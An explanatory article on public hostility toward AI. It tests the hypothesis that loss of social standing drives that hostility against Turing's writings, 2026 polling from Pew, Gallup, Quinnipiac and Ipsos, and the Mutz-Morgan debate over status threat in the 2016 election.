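# Public hostility toward AI and the status-threat explanation

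## The status-threat explanation and where it came from

Public hostility toward artificial intelligence (AI) is the anger and contempt that some people direct at AI systems, the companies that build them and the people who use them. The obvious possible causes are fear for jobs, moral objection and distrust of the technology companies. A less obvious one is loss of social standing. Many people are respected for something they do well, and they may lose some of that respect when a machine does it as well, even if they keep their jobs. The status-threat explanation is the hypothesis that this loss, or the prospect of it, is a main reason people are hostile toward AI and debate it so heatedly.

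Public hostility toward AI was evident at graduation ceremonies in the United States in 2026. When Gloria Caulfield, a real estate developer, told graduates at the University of Central Florida that the rise of AI "is the next Industrial Revolution", the crowd booed her. In *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, Schlott (2026) counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard speakers discuss AI that season. Audiences booed some speakers who praised the technology and cheered others who criticized it. In *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard*, General (2026) reported that the comedian drew loud applause there for telling students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI".

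Caulfield's sentence contains no insult, and many people who fear AI would agree with it as a forecast. The graduates could have booed it for several reasons, and the booing alone doesn't show which. They may have been thinking of the job market; Schlott thought the speeches fed an anxiety students already had. They may have taken the sentence to mean that the ability their degree certifies would soon impress nobody. Perhaps they object to AI on principle, or did not want to hear it praised by a property developer. The speaker can matter, as it may have when University of Arizona graduates booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for praising AI in May 2026. Students had also been protesting over his record, according to University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026).

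### Terms and premises

Status is the respect and deference a person or group receives from others, as distinct from income. Two radiologists on the same salary can differ in status if colleagues bring difficult scans to only one of them. Status threat is the expectation or experience of losing standing relative to others, as when an illustrator's friends start admiring the images their phones generate instead of her portraits. Material interest is what a person stands to gain or lose in income and job security. A translator's material interest is at stake when an agency halves its rate per word.

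Hostility means anger, contempt or punishing behaviour toward AI, its makers or its users, as distinct from worry or reasoned opposition. The Florida graduates showed hostility when they booed. A graduate who loses sleep over job applications is worried, and one who asks a senator for a licensing law is opposed, but neither is hostile in this sense. Even a minor target can draw hostility. Miller (2026), in *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study*, reported that thirteen authors who had joined a little-known study in 2022 were facing a backlash for it four years later.

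With those terms in place, the status-threat explanation comes to four premises:

1. AI lowers the standing people draw from skill, or people expect it to.
2. The people affected perceive this.
3. Perceived loss of standing produces anger, beyond worry or opposition.
4. This cause outweighs the others in explaining how heated the debate is.

Each of these premises could be false even if the ones before it are true. Premise 1 is about how people give respect, and it does not follow from a machine becoming good at something. Chess is a difficult case for it, because no human can beat the best programs, yet people still admire strong players. People may admire a skill partly for the effort behind it, in which case a machine's performance need not make a person's less admirable. But most skilled work is not done for an audience, and a client who wants a contract translated probably cares more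 about the result than the effort behind it.

Premise 2 is needed because employers, clients and forecasters can all expect a skill to lose its prestige before the people who have the skill expect it. A copywriter may not know that everyone else at her firm has stopped thinking much of copywriting. She has lost standing, but the loss cannot be what makes her angry, because she does not know about it.

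Premise 3 is the main psychological claim. People who lose standing can also feel ashamed, give up, or quietly learn the new tool to win back respect, so it takes evidence to show that anger is the usual response, or even a common one. Such evidence is hard to interpret because standing and income tend to fall together. An angry translator whose rates have halved has lost some of both, and we can't tell from her anger alone which loss caused it. The informative cases are people who can lose standing without losing income, such as an amateur painter who never sold a picture or a professor with tenure.

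Premise 4 is a comparison, so evidence about status alone cannot establish it. Suppose that removing every threat to standing would remove a tenth of the anger in the debate, and removing every threat to income would remove half. Premises 1 to 3 would then be true and premise 4 false. The first three premises also concern only people whose standing rests on a skill that AI can perform or might soon perform. The debate includes retired people, parents worried about their children, and others who have no such skill at stake but can be as angry as anyone. Status threat might therefore explain nearly all the anger among illustrators but little of the anger in the debate overall.

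A weaker version of the explanation drops premise 4, the claim that status matters more than money or principle, and treats status as one cause of hostility among several. It needs only the first three premises: there is a loss or an expected loss, people notice it, and it makes some of them angry. This version is fairly easy to believe, because it would be surprising if nobody's pride came into an argument about machines that write and draw. For the same reason, it is not very informative. Only the strong version, which includes premise 4, would change how an outsider reads the debate. It is easy to assume the strong version by accident, by showing that some critics of AI feel slighted and then treating that as the main reason for their hostility.

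### Turing on the intellectuals

Before any intelligent machine existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing was already explaining resistance to such machines by what people had to lose from them. His best-known statement of the idea is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, now usually known as the Turing test. The paper goes through the objections Turing expected to the idea that a machine could think. He named the second the "Heads in the Sand" objection. People who raise it feel that it "would be too dreadful" if machines could think, and so they "hope and believe" that machines can't.

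Turing admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought the feeling "affects most of us who think about it at all". He attributed this feeling to people's wish to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation. They would most like to see humanity proved necessarily superior, because then it would be in no danger of losing its "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be "quite strong in intellectual people", because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

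A thinking machine undermines the belief that humans rank highest if that belief rests on our ability to think, but leaves it more or less intact if it rests on an immortal soul. Resistance should therefore be strongest among people who value intellect most, whatever they know about computers. The status-threat explanation has the same structure as Turing's argument but concerns a different kind of standing. Turing was writing about the standing of the species, and a scholar could feel that threat while keeping a chair, a salary and the admiration of every colleague. Premise 1 is about the standing of particular people relative to other people. Someone who is both proud of human reason and professionally good at reasoning would probably feel both threats, even though they are distinct.

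Turing had no survey evidence for any of this. He opens the paper by calling it absurd to look for the answer to "Can machines think?" in a Gallup poll, and he was surely right, but a poll can find out who feels threatened by a thinking machine. His own view of who feels threatened also changed a little. In a 1948 report he wrote that the unwillingness to admit rivals in intellectual power was as common among intellectual people as among others, and added that intellectual people had more to lose. By 1950 he expected it to be strong in them in particular.

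Turing answered most of the objections in the paper with an argument, but he wrote that this one was not "sufficiently substantial to require refutation". He thought consolation would be more appropriate and suggested that it might be sought in the transmigration of souls, a joke probably aimed at the theological objection he had just dealt with. His refusal to refute the objection is more serious. The objection moves from "it would be dreadful if machines could think" to "machines cannot think", but how dreadful something would be has no bearing on whether it is possible. The objection therefore contains no claim about machines to refute, only a wish, and the kind response to someone with such a wish is to comfort them.

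Turing's reply only answers an argument about what machines can do. It doesn't answer someone who grants that machines can think but argues that nobody should build them because the consequences would be dreadful. In that argument, the consequences are the evidence. Turing also didn't treat a hint of wounded pride as a reason to stop arguing. Another objection in the paper starts from theorems in logic showing that any given machine must fail on certain questions. Turing noticed that catching a machine out in this way "gives us a certain feeling of superiority", but he still answered the objection. He pointed out that people often get questions wrong themselves, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once.

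Turing did not discuss jobs in the 1950 paper, but he had done so in a lecture in London in February 1947 on the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with the machine into its "masters", who would write its programs, and its "servants", who would feed it punched cards and repair it. He expected the machine to take over from both. The masters were at risk because a programmer can hand any technique to the computer once it becomes routine. But they might refuse to let this happen, and might protect themselves by making their work seem mysterious and offering excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. Turing called a reaction of this kind "a very real danger". The masters' motive is material, since they want to keep their jobs, but their method depends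 on status, because mystification only works for people whom others already defer to.

Neither the 1947 talk nor the 1948 report appeared in print during Turing's lifetime, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes, so most readers first saw his thinking on the subject in the 1950 paper. He brought the worry about jobs to the public in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a radio talk on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were a real possibility and to consider the consequences of building them. He predicted that the project would meet fierce resistance unless religious toleration had come a long way since Galileo's time. He also predicted great opposition from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job".

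Turing thought the intellectuals would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to "keep one's intelligence up to the standard set by the machines". The version of the talk published in the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* in 1996 mentions only this effort to keep up, while the philosopher Jack Copeland's edition also has people "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". In both versions, Turing went straight on to say that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we would have to expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

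This is thin reassurance, because Turing did not say who would pay intellectuals for the work he expected them to have. Even if he was right about the jobs, the intellectuals would lose rank, since they would spend their days struggling to learn from machines that were getting further ahead of them. In another broadcast of the same year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he made a similar point about humanity in general, saying that if machines came to think better than people do, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". How seriously he meant any of this is open to dispute. Copeland called the prophecy of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff", and Turing clearly enjoyed teasing the learned. But he returned to the point about intellectuals in 1947, 1948, 1950 and 1951, which suggests he was not merely joking.

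Turing's remarks are a good precedent for premises 1 and 2, at least among intellectuals, and the same idea appears in current discussion of class anxiety among knowledge workers. They give much less support to premise 3. Turing expected people with something to lose to react with disbelief, obfuscation and opposition. His only hint of anything more punitive is his mention of Galileo, whom the Church put on trial, and he connected that with religious intolerance. In 1950 it was also easy to deny that a machine would ever think, and people who are comfortable in their denial have little reason to shout. The graduates in Florida probably booed because they feared Caulfield was right, not because they thought she was exaggerating. They were also several thousand young people at a public university rather than the intellectuals Turing had in mind, and it would take polls to show how many others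 share their anger.

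## How hostile the public is toward AI

Far more Americans view AI negatively than positively, but pollsters seldom ask whether people are angry about it. They usually ask how concerned people are, or whether AI will do more harm than good, and someone can answer either question negatively without being angry. The polls are therefore good evidence of how many people dislike AI, but fairly poor evidence of hostility.

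### What Americans tell pollsters

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked Americans nearly the same question every year since 2021: whether the growing use of AI in everyday life leaves them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were both equally.

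In November 2021, 37% of U.S. adults surveyed by Pew Research Center were mostly concerned about AI. The figure was 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, but reached 52% by the summer of 2023. Pew had changed its wording after the first survey, which defined AI for respondents and referred to "computer programs". The new wording probably didn't cause the jump, because the December 2022 survey already used it and got almost the same answers as the first. The national figure has hardly moved since 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the share who were mostly concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

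Gallup, which polls on AI with Bentley University, also gives respondents a middle option. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, 9% think it does more good than harm, and 52% think it does equal amounts of both. The share who think it does more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to about its 2023 level in 2026. Among those aged 18 to 29, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

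For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives, with no middle answer offered. In that poll, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, compared with 44% and 38% in April 2025. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so much of the shift may have come from undecided people deciding against AI, and less of it from enthusiasts changing sides.

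Because the questions differ so much, it would be easy to pick the poll that suits one's argument. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. He left out polls of internet volunteers, which can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, while Pew found 3% in a random sample. The five surveys were the three above, one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and one that the polling company Ipsos carried out for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in October. In the Ipsos poll, 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026).

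| Pollster | Date and sample (2026) | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June, 3,488 adults | Their feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | May, 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | March, 1,397 adults | Harm or good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | none | 34% |
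| Ipsos for ABC News | October, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

The Gallup and Quinnipiac questions are similar enough to give a rough idea of how a middle answer affects the results. If both polls had reached the same people, the 52% who chose Gallup's middle answer would split into 16 points for harm, 25 for good and 11 for no opinion once that answer was removed. This is only an illustration, since Gallup asked about society in general and Quinnipiac about people's own lives, and they used different methods two months apart. But it suggests that the people in the middle lean slightly in AI's favour. If so, offering a middle answer removes the majority for harm but also makes enthusiasts look much scarcer, because critics outnumber them by more than four to one in Gallup's poll and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

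People who choose the middle may be both hopeful and worried about AI rather than indifferent. Before Gallup began a worldwide survey about AI, it tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that when asked "does AI make you feel more hopeful or more worried?", participants objected to having to choose. A woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A man in South Africa proudly called ChatGPT the fifteenth employee of his company, but he was uneasy about what it would do to jobs in his country and afraid that it might kill us. Gallup dropped the question and asked about each emotion separately. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found the same mixture on a larger scale, with excitement and nervousness nearly equal worldwide and often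 felt by the same people.

### Worry, disapproval, opposition and hostility

These results measure at least four different attitudes, though news reports tend to treat them all as measures of a single public mood about AI. Worry is the expectation that AI may bring something bad, while disapproval is the judgement that it is bad on balance. Someone can also oppose a particular use of AI without disapproving of the rest. For example, a parent may want chatbots kept out of schools but be glad to have one at work. Hostility, as defined earlier, is separate from all three.

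Pew's question is about worry, as is a Quinnipiac question on how concerned people are about AI, to which 80% of adults answered "very" or "somewhat". The Gallup, Quinnipiac and Ipsos questions about harm and good are closer to disapproval, although "more harm than good" is partly a forecast, which a person can make without feeling much about it. Worry and disapproval don't always go together. If 80% of adults are concerned and only 55% expect more harm than good in their daily lives, at least a quarter are concerned but don't expect more harm.

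Opposition to AI depends heavily on how it is used, which suggests that people don't simply dislike the technology. Quinnipiac found that 80% were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor that assigned their tasks and set their schedule, and that 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. Most also opposed an AI data centre in their community, with electricity and water use among the main reasons. But people were evenly split on whether the military should use AI for surveillance for security purposes, and on whether AI would do more harm or good in health care. When asked about an AI tool proven to read medical scans better than humans, 81% wanted the tool and a person together, and 14% wanted the person alone.

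Questions about the pace of development measure a policy preference. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. This is a moderate position, and although some people who hold it are surely furious, their answers to these questions don't distinguish them from those who aren't.

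Gallup surveyed 1,572 members of Generation Z, roughly teenagers and people in their twenties, about AI between 24 February and 4 March 2026 (Route Fifty, *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*, 2026). The share who agreed that AI makes them angry rose from 22% to 31% in a year, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18% (Axios, *Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026).

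This is the best figure available on hostility, but it covers only the young, whose opinions have soured faster than anyone else's. Even among them, more than two-thirds did not report anger. The figure also doesn't show whom or what the rest are angry at. Students may be angry at the companies that make AI, at classmates who cheat with it, or at a school that keeps changing its rules. Zach Hrynowski, an education researcher at Gallup, suggested that the rise may reflect worse prospects for entry-level workers, which would make it at least partly a matter of material interest.

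The evidence on hostility among adults of all ages is only indirect. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". As Roser observes, people who feel strongly about AI are mostly against it. Strong disapproval isn't the same as anger, so the 17% isn't an estimate of how many adults are hostile. Still, most of the 80% who are concerned about AI are probably not hostile to it.

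### Hostile conduct

The booing at the 2026 graduation ceremonies was certainly hostile, and it fits the polls, in which the graduating students' age group has turned against AI most. But the ceremonies are a poor guide to how many students feel that way. A few hundred people in an arena can drown out a speaker while thousands sit quietly, and those who disagree with the booing have no equally loud way to object. Booing in a crowd also carries no risk, so it takes less anger than confronting someone alone. Schlott counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard about AI at all, out of the country's thousands of colleges, and ceremonies where the audience clapped politely for a remark about innovation do not make the news.

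More serious incidents have been rarer. Reuters reported that in February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed a driverless Waymo taxi and someone set it on fire. In November 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their office after an apparent threat from a person once associated with the protest group Stop AI.

Incidents like these are serious for the people in danger, but they are almost no evidence of how the public at large feels about AI. The United States has more than 250 million adults. If one in a million were ready to attack an AI company or its property, there would be over 250 such people, enough for years of news stories. A poll the size of Pew's would most likely include none of them, and their number could double or halve without any change in what ordinary people think. The attackers' motives are also often unclear.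 The crowd in Chinatown had come out for Lunar New Year, and some of the people who attacked the car may have had no opinion about AI.

### Rising use and the worried West

Americans are using AI more while thinking worse of it, and any explanation of their dislike, whether it appeals to status, money or principle, has to account for both trends. Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. The share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points. Among Generation Z, 51% use AI every week, four points more than a year before, according to the Walton Family Foundation (2026).

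If 73% of adults have used AI and 55% expect it to do more harm than good in their lives, at least 28% of adults must be in both groups. Non-users may be growing more critical as everyone around them takes up the technology, but they can't account for all of the criticism.

Some people who dislike AI may have little choice about using it. About half of the white-collar workers in Quinnipiac's poll use AI in their jobs, and an employee whose manager expects it, or a student whose classmates all use it, can depend on AI and still resent it. Others may find AI useful but dislike the effect they think it will have on everyone else. Some may dislike it because they have found out how good it is. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 how AI compares with people at various tasks, and the share who think it does worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for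 medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as a person.

The last possibility fits the status-threat explanation best, because people are unlikely to feel that a machine threatens their standing until they think it is capable. But they are unlikely to fear for their income until then either. People who say they know more about AI tend to be both more concerned and more optimistic about it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also much more likely to expect more good than harm, by 40% to 22%.

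People in rich countries, where AI is widely used, tend to be more pessimistic about it than people in poorer ones. In September 2026 Gallup published early results from a worldwide survey it is conducting with Microsoft. Diego-Rosell (2026) reported in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries polled so far, but that concern is high in Western countries. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

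Gallup named this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quoted Diego-Rosell as saying that frequent users trust AI more and worry less, although nobody knows whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or comfortable people use it more. The pattern is a paradox because worry was nonetheless high in Canada, the Netherlands, Ireland, New Zealand, Malta and the United Kingdom. Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results from some larger European countries, including Germany and France, so the details of the pattern may change. The pattern is also milder than its name suggests, because the United States was the only Western country surveyed where negative feelings prevailed.

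Pew asked people in 37 countries how AI would affect jobs, and more expected losses than gains (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Expecting losses was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). A smaller poll described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* also found the most pessimism in advanced economies, especially the United States and Canada.

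The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, which summarises a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, gives three possible reasons why people in richer countries are gloomier about AI, though the researchers admit these are hard to test. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills. Workers in richer countries may know more about information technology and therefore about its dangers. Generative AI also automates service tasks, which make up more of the work in developed economies. Diego-Rosell suggested that people who are already anxious about their circumstances may extend that anxiety to AI. This seems a plausible explanation for Palestine but a much weaker one for New Zealand.

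South Korea and Brazil are problems for anyone who uses the point about service work to defend the status-threat explanation. The argument would be that a rich country has more people whose standing rests on writing, analysing and advising, and so more people whose status AI could threaten. South Korea is rich, highly educated and famous for its competition over academic credentials, so if threatened status were the main cause, Koreans should be among the most worried people in the world. But when Pew polled 25 countries in 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of any country polled, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported. India was slightly higher, at 19%. Brazil is much poorer than South Korea, yet about half of its adults were mostly concerned, a level close to that of the United States, Italy and Australia in Pew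 Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*.

Within the United States, the relationship with income is reversed. Quinnipiac found that 52% of people in households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 41% expected more harm than good. In households earning less than $50,000, the figures were 26% and 60%. White-collar workers were also more favourable than blue-collar workers, although more white-collar workers expected harm than good. These subgroups are small, and the question measures disapproval rather than anger, so a minority of professionals could be furious without the totals showing it. But the Americans who earn the most from skilled work, and probably get much of its prestige, are on average the least negative about AI.

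## Threats to income, to social standing and to human uniqueness

High earners in the United States may be calmer about AI because their income is safe or because people still admire what they do, and we cannot tell which from the polls. Besides threatening income or status, AI may also produce human uniqueness threat, the sense that machines erode what sets humans apart, whatever happens to one's own job. Turing described this threat when he wrote about people who wanted humanity to keep its commanding position. The status-threat explanation concerns only status, so anger over lost wages or humanity's dignity is evidence for a rival explanation.

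### A translator with a salary for life

A hypothetical translator's employer has guaranteed her salary for life, but machines now translate as well as she does, and translation no longer impresses anyone. Colleagues who used to bring her difficult passages paste them into a program instead, and when she tells strangers what she does, they ask whether that is still a job. Because her income is safe, any anger she feels can't be about money.

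Her anger could still come from resentment at her own fall in other people's eyes, or from seeing a machine do something she thought only humans could do. To isolate status threat, suppose she always regarded translation as a sort of code-breaking and expected computers to master it. Then she has lost only her rank relative to other people. She minds that clients now thank the young man who runs the software and that her sister, a dentist, has become the clever one in the family.

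Bad software can threaten the translator's income alone. Suppose it produces clumsy translations that nobody admires, but it costs almost nothing, and the agencies decide that the translations are good enough. This time she has no guaranteed salary, and her fees halve. Reviewers still praise her and other translators still envy her ear for language, so she is like the many poets who are admired but earn little. She also has no reason to think that a machine has matched a human gift.

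She would face only the threat to human uniqueness if she still had her salary and the admiration of readers, who buy books because her name is on the cover. Suppose that one evening she reads a machine's translation of a poem from a language she doesn't know, and it moves her. She used to believe that only someone who had grieved could write those lines, and now she doesn't. Nobody's opinion of her has changed, and she isn't comparing herself with the machine, since she could never have translated that poem.

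Different people would share the anger of each of these three versions of the translator. If income matters most, the angriest people should be those whose jobs AI can do cheaply and who have few savings and poor prospects elsewhere. Tenured professors, pensioners and amateurs should be fairly relaxed. A wage guarantee or a law reserving some work for humans would calm most of those who are angry, while praise would do little for them because they already have it.

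If hostility toward AI comes from a threat to status, tenure should do little to reduce it, and an amateur painter who never sold a picture could be as angry as a professional. The people most admired for their skill would have the most status to lose. Their anger should be directed at particular people, such as a novice who passes off a machine's work as talent, as well as at companies. Credit for human work, perhaps through prizes or labels, would calm them, and so would a reputation for using the new tools better than anyone else. A guaranteed salary might make them angrier if everyone knew it was charity.

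The threat to status also depends on whose respect a person wants. A machine that surpasses every translator doesn't change how translators rank among themselves, but it lowers their standing relative to other professions, such as dentistry. Translators who care mainly about their colleagues' opinions should therefore feel less threatened than those who want to impress people outside the profession. This prediction can't be tested just by asking people whether AI threatens their profession.

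A threat to human uniqueness should affect people across occupations. A plumber may feel it as strongly as a translator if he believes that intellect or creativity makes humans special. Salaries and prizes wouldn't ease this threat, but a machine's failure or another reason to think well of humans might. Carrier Management (2022) described an online experiment with 400 people which found that self-affirmation may ease fears about robots. The exercise encouraged people to think positively about themselves and their uniquely human characteristics. Because this combines personal pride with pride in the species, and the fears were partly about jobs, the result doesn't show which threat the exercise eased.

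A person who faces none of these threats may still be angry about AI, out of sympathy for someone else or from moral conviction. In practice, the threats usually occur together.

### The dispute over the 2016 election

Political scientists and sociologists have already debated how to separate income from social standing when explaining why Americans elected Donald Trump in 2016. Diana Mutz, a political scientist, argued in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018) that the main motive was a fear among high-status groups, such as white people, Christians and men, that they were losing their dominant position, both at home as the country became more diverse and abroad as other powers rose. She rejected the popular account that voters whom the economy had left behind were punishing the party in power.

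Mutz's main evidence was a panel, a survey that returns to the same people. It covered about 1,200 voters, interviewed in October 2012 and again in October 2016, according to Penn Almanac's *Status, Not Economic Hardship, Drove Voters in 2016*. A panel lets researchers compare each person with themselves four years earlier. Poor and rich voters differ in upbringing, region, temperament and much else, and any of these could explain why they vote differently. But most of these things stay the same for one person over four years, so they can't explain why that person changed. Mutz used fixed-effects regression, which relates the change in a person's circumstances or attitudes to the change in their support for the Republican candidate.

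Contrary to the popular account, Mutz found no sign that people whose finances had worsened warmed to Trump more than they had to Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012. Changes in household income, losing a job, feeling worse off and believing that trade had hurt one's family made no detectable difference. People moved toward Trump if they had become keener on some groups dominating others, an attitude psychologists call "social dominance orientation". They also moved toward him if the Democratic candidate's position on trade, immigration or China had drifted further from their own. Mutz estimated that trade raised the probability of voting Republican by almost five percentage points and that rising social dominance orientation raised it by one.

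A second survey from October 2016 seemed to confirm this. On Mutz's scale of warmth toward Trump relative to Hillary Clinton, people without a college degree scored 1.35 points higher than graduates. Controlling for economic circumstances reduced the gap to 0.99, while controlling for status threat instead reduced it to 0.17. Mutz concluded that lacking a degree had mattered because people without one were more likely to feel that their group's status was threatened.

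The study's weak point is that its panel survey had no direct question about racial status threat. Mutz inferred it from attitudes to trade, immigration and China, and from social dominance orientation, which earlier research had found rises when people feel threatened. But people who call China a threat may be worried about American supremacy or about their own jobs.

In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), the sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed Mutz's data, mostly by reclassifying the survey questions. He counted opinions on trade and China as material interests, since Trump had presented both as matters of working-class jobs, and put immigration and isolationism in a mixed category. Among white respondents, people without a degree were about 24 percentage points more likely to prefer Trump to Clinton, after adjusting for background characteristics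 other than party. Adjusting for material interests reduced the gap to about 7 points, and adding the mixed category reduced it to 1. The remaining status questions could also reduce it to less than 1 point without the economic ones. Morgan concluded that the contest between the two explanations was "probably a tie".

Both sets of questions can explain the same gap because people's answers to one set tend to correlate with their answers to the other. Adjusting for either set then removes most of the gap, but this does not show that the other set is irrelevant.

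In Morgan's analysis of the panel, material variables accounted for 8.5% of the variation in how people's relative warmth toward the Republican had changed, against 3.5% for status threat, even though he had conceded immigration to the status side. This apparent reversal of Mutz's finding comes almost entirely from one question, about whether the national economy was improving, which accounted for 7.9% by itself. On the status side, immigration accounted for 3.1% by itself and social dominance orientation for only 0.5%. None of the questions that both scholars accepted as measures of a person's own finances reached 2%. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the questions about the national economy and immigration, whose meaning is in dispute.

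Morgan also reported that Mutz's model of actual votes did not compare each person with their earlier self, although Mutz had described it that way. Such a comparison was hardly possible because only 51 people in the sample had switched parties, 25 to Trump and 26 to Clinton. Mutz's estimates of five points and one point came from that model, so this criticism applies to them.

In her reply, Mutz (2018) argued that Morgan's labels contradicted decades of research. Studies of trade had found that people's opinions depend very little on their own industry or skills, and much more on how they think trade affects the country and how they feel about foreigners. Judgements of the national economy mostly follow party loyalty, and partisans change them almost immediately when the presidency changes hands. She also asked why Black and other minority workers, whom the recession had hurt more, had not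 turned to Trump in large numbers, and why his supporters opposed a more generous safety net. Most people in her panel felt better off in 2016 than in 2012, so any vote based on their finances should have helped Clinton.

This is a strong reply to the claim that personal hardship drove the shift to Trump, but a weaker defence of status threat, because those are not the only two possible explanations. A person who opposes trade because she thinks it harms the country is showing sociotropic concern, which is concern for how society as a whole will fare. She may not be anxious about her own wages or her group's rank. Morgan also used "material interests" to include hopes about future policy and grievances about the past, so he and Mutz were partly talking about different things. In an essay on economic anxiety, the political scientist Morris Fiorina observed that one scholar may treat a variable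 as cultural while another treats it as economic (Fiorina 2024).

In a rejoinder quoted in *Continuing discussion of status threat and presidential elections*, Morgan pointed out that Mutz's estimate of the effect of social dominance orientation was 0.206 for 2012 and 0.184 for 2016. If the effect was no stronger when Trump ran than when Romney did, it is hard to see how it explains what was new about Trump.

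Social dominance orientation is also an awkward measure for AI. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* described an experiment in which some people read an article that presented robots as a threat and others read one that dismissed the idea. Those who read the threatening article reported less control over their lives, and people who felt less in control had a stronger preference for strict social hierarchies. That preference may therefore grow because people feel powerless, even if they have not lost any status.

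### What a correlation with threat can show

If a survey found that illustrators who agree that "AI threatens my profession" are much angrier at AI than those who disagree, this would not support the status-threat explanation over its rivals. An illustrator could agree while thinking about her fees, her reputation or the nature of art. Rewording the statement to "AI will devalue my skills" wouldn't help, since a skill can lose market value or prestige. The anger may also come before the belief. Someone who already detests AI will probably agree with most unflattering statements about it, just as partisans call the economy bad when the other party is in power.

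Adjusting for income does not solve the problem either, because an illustrator who is well paid now may still fear earning less next year. One threat may also cause another. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, a study of employees, treats the risk of losing one's occupation to AI as a cause of identity threat at work. If that is right, adjusting for identity threat will hide part of the effect of fearing for one's job and make material interest look less important than it is.

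National samples can also miss threats that fall on only a few occupations. Mutz conceded that economic self-interest affects attitudes to immigration in some special cases, such as American technology workers' views of Indians on skilled-worker visas. These workers face direct competition that most Americans do not. AI may have the same uneven effect, so a national poll could find almost no link between income and anger even if illustrators and translators were furious about their fees. It could miss their status threat for the same reason.

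More convincing evidence would come from people who face one threat but not the others, or from experiments that change only one threat. The best-known experiment of this kind held job loss constant and varied who took the job.

### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but would rather lose their own job to a robot than to another person. The project consisted of 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology* by the Technical University of Munich, where two of the researchers worked.

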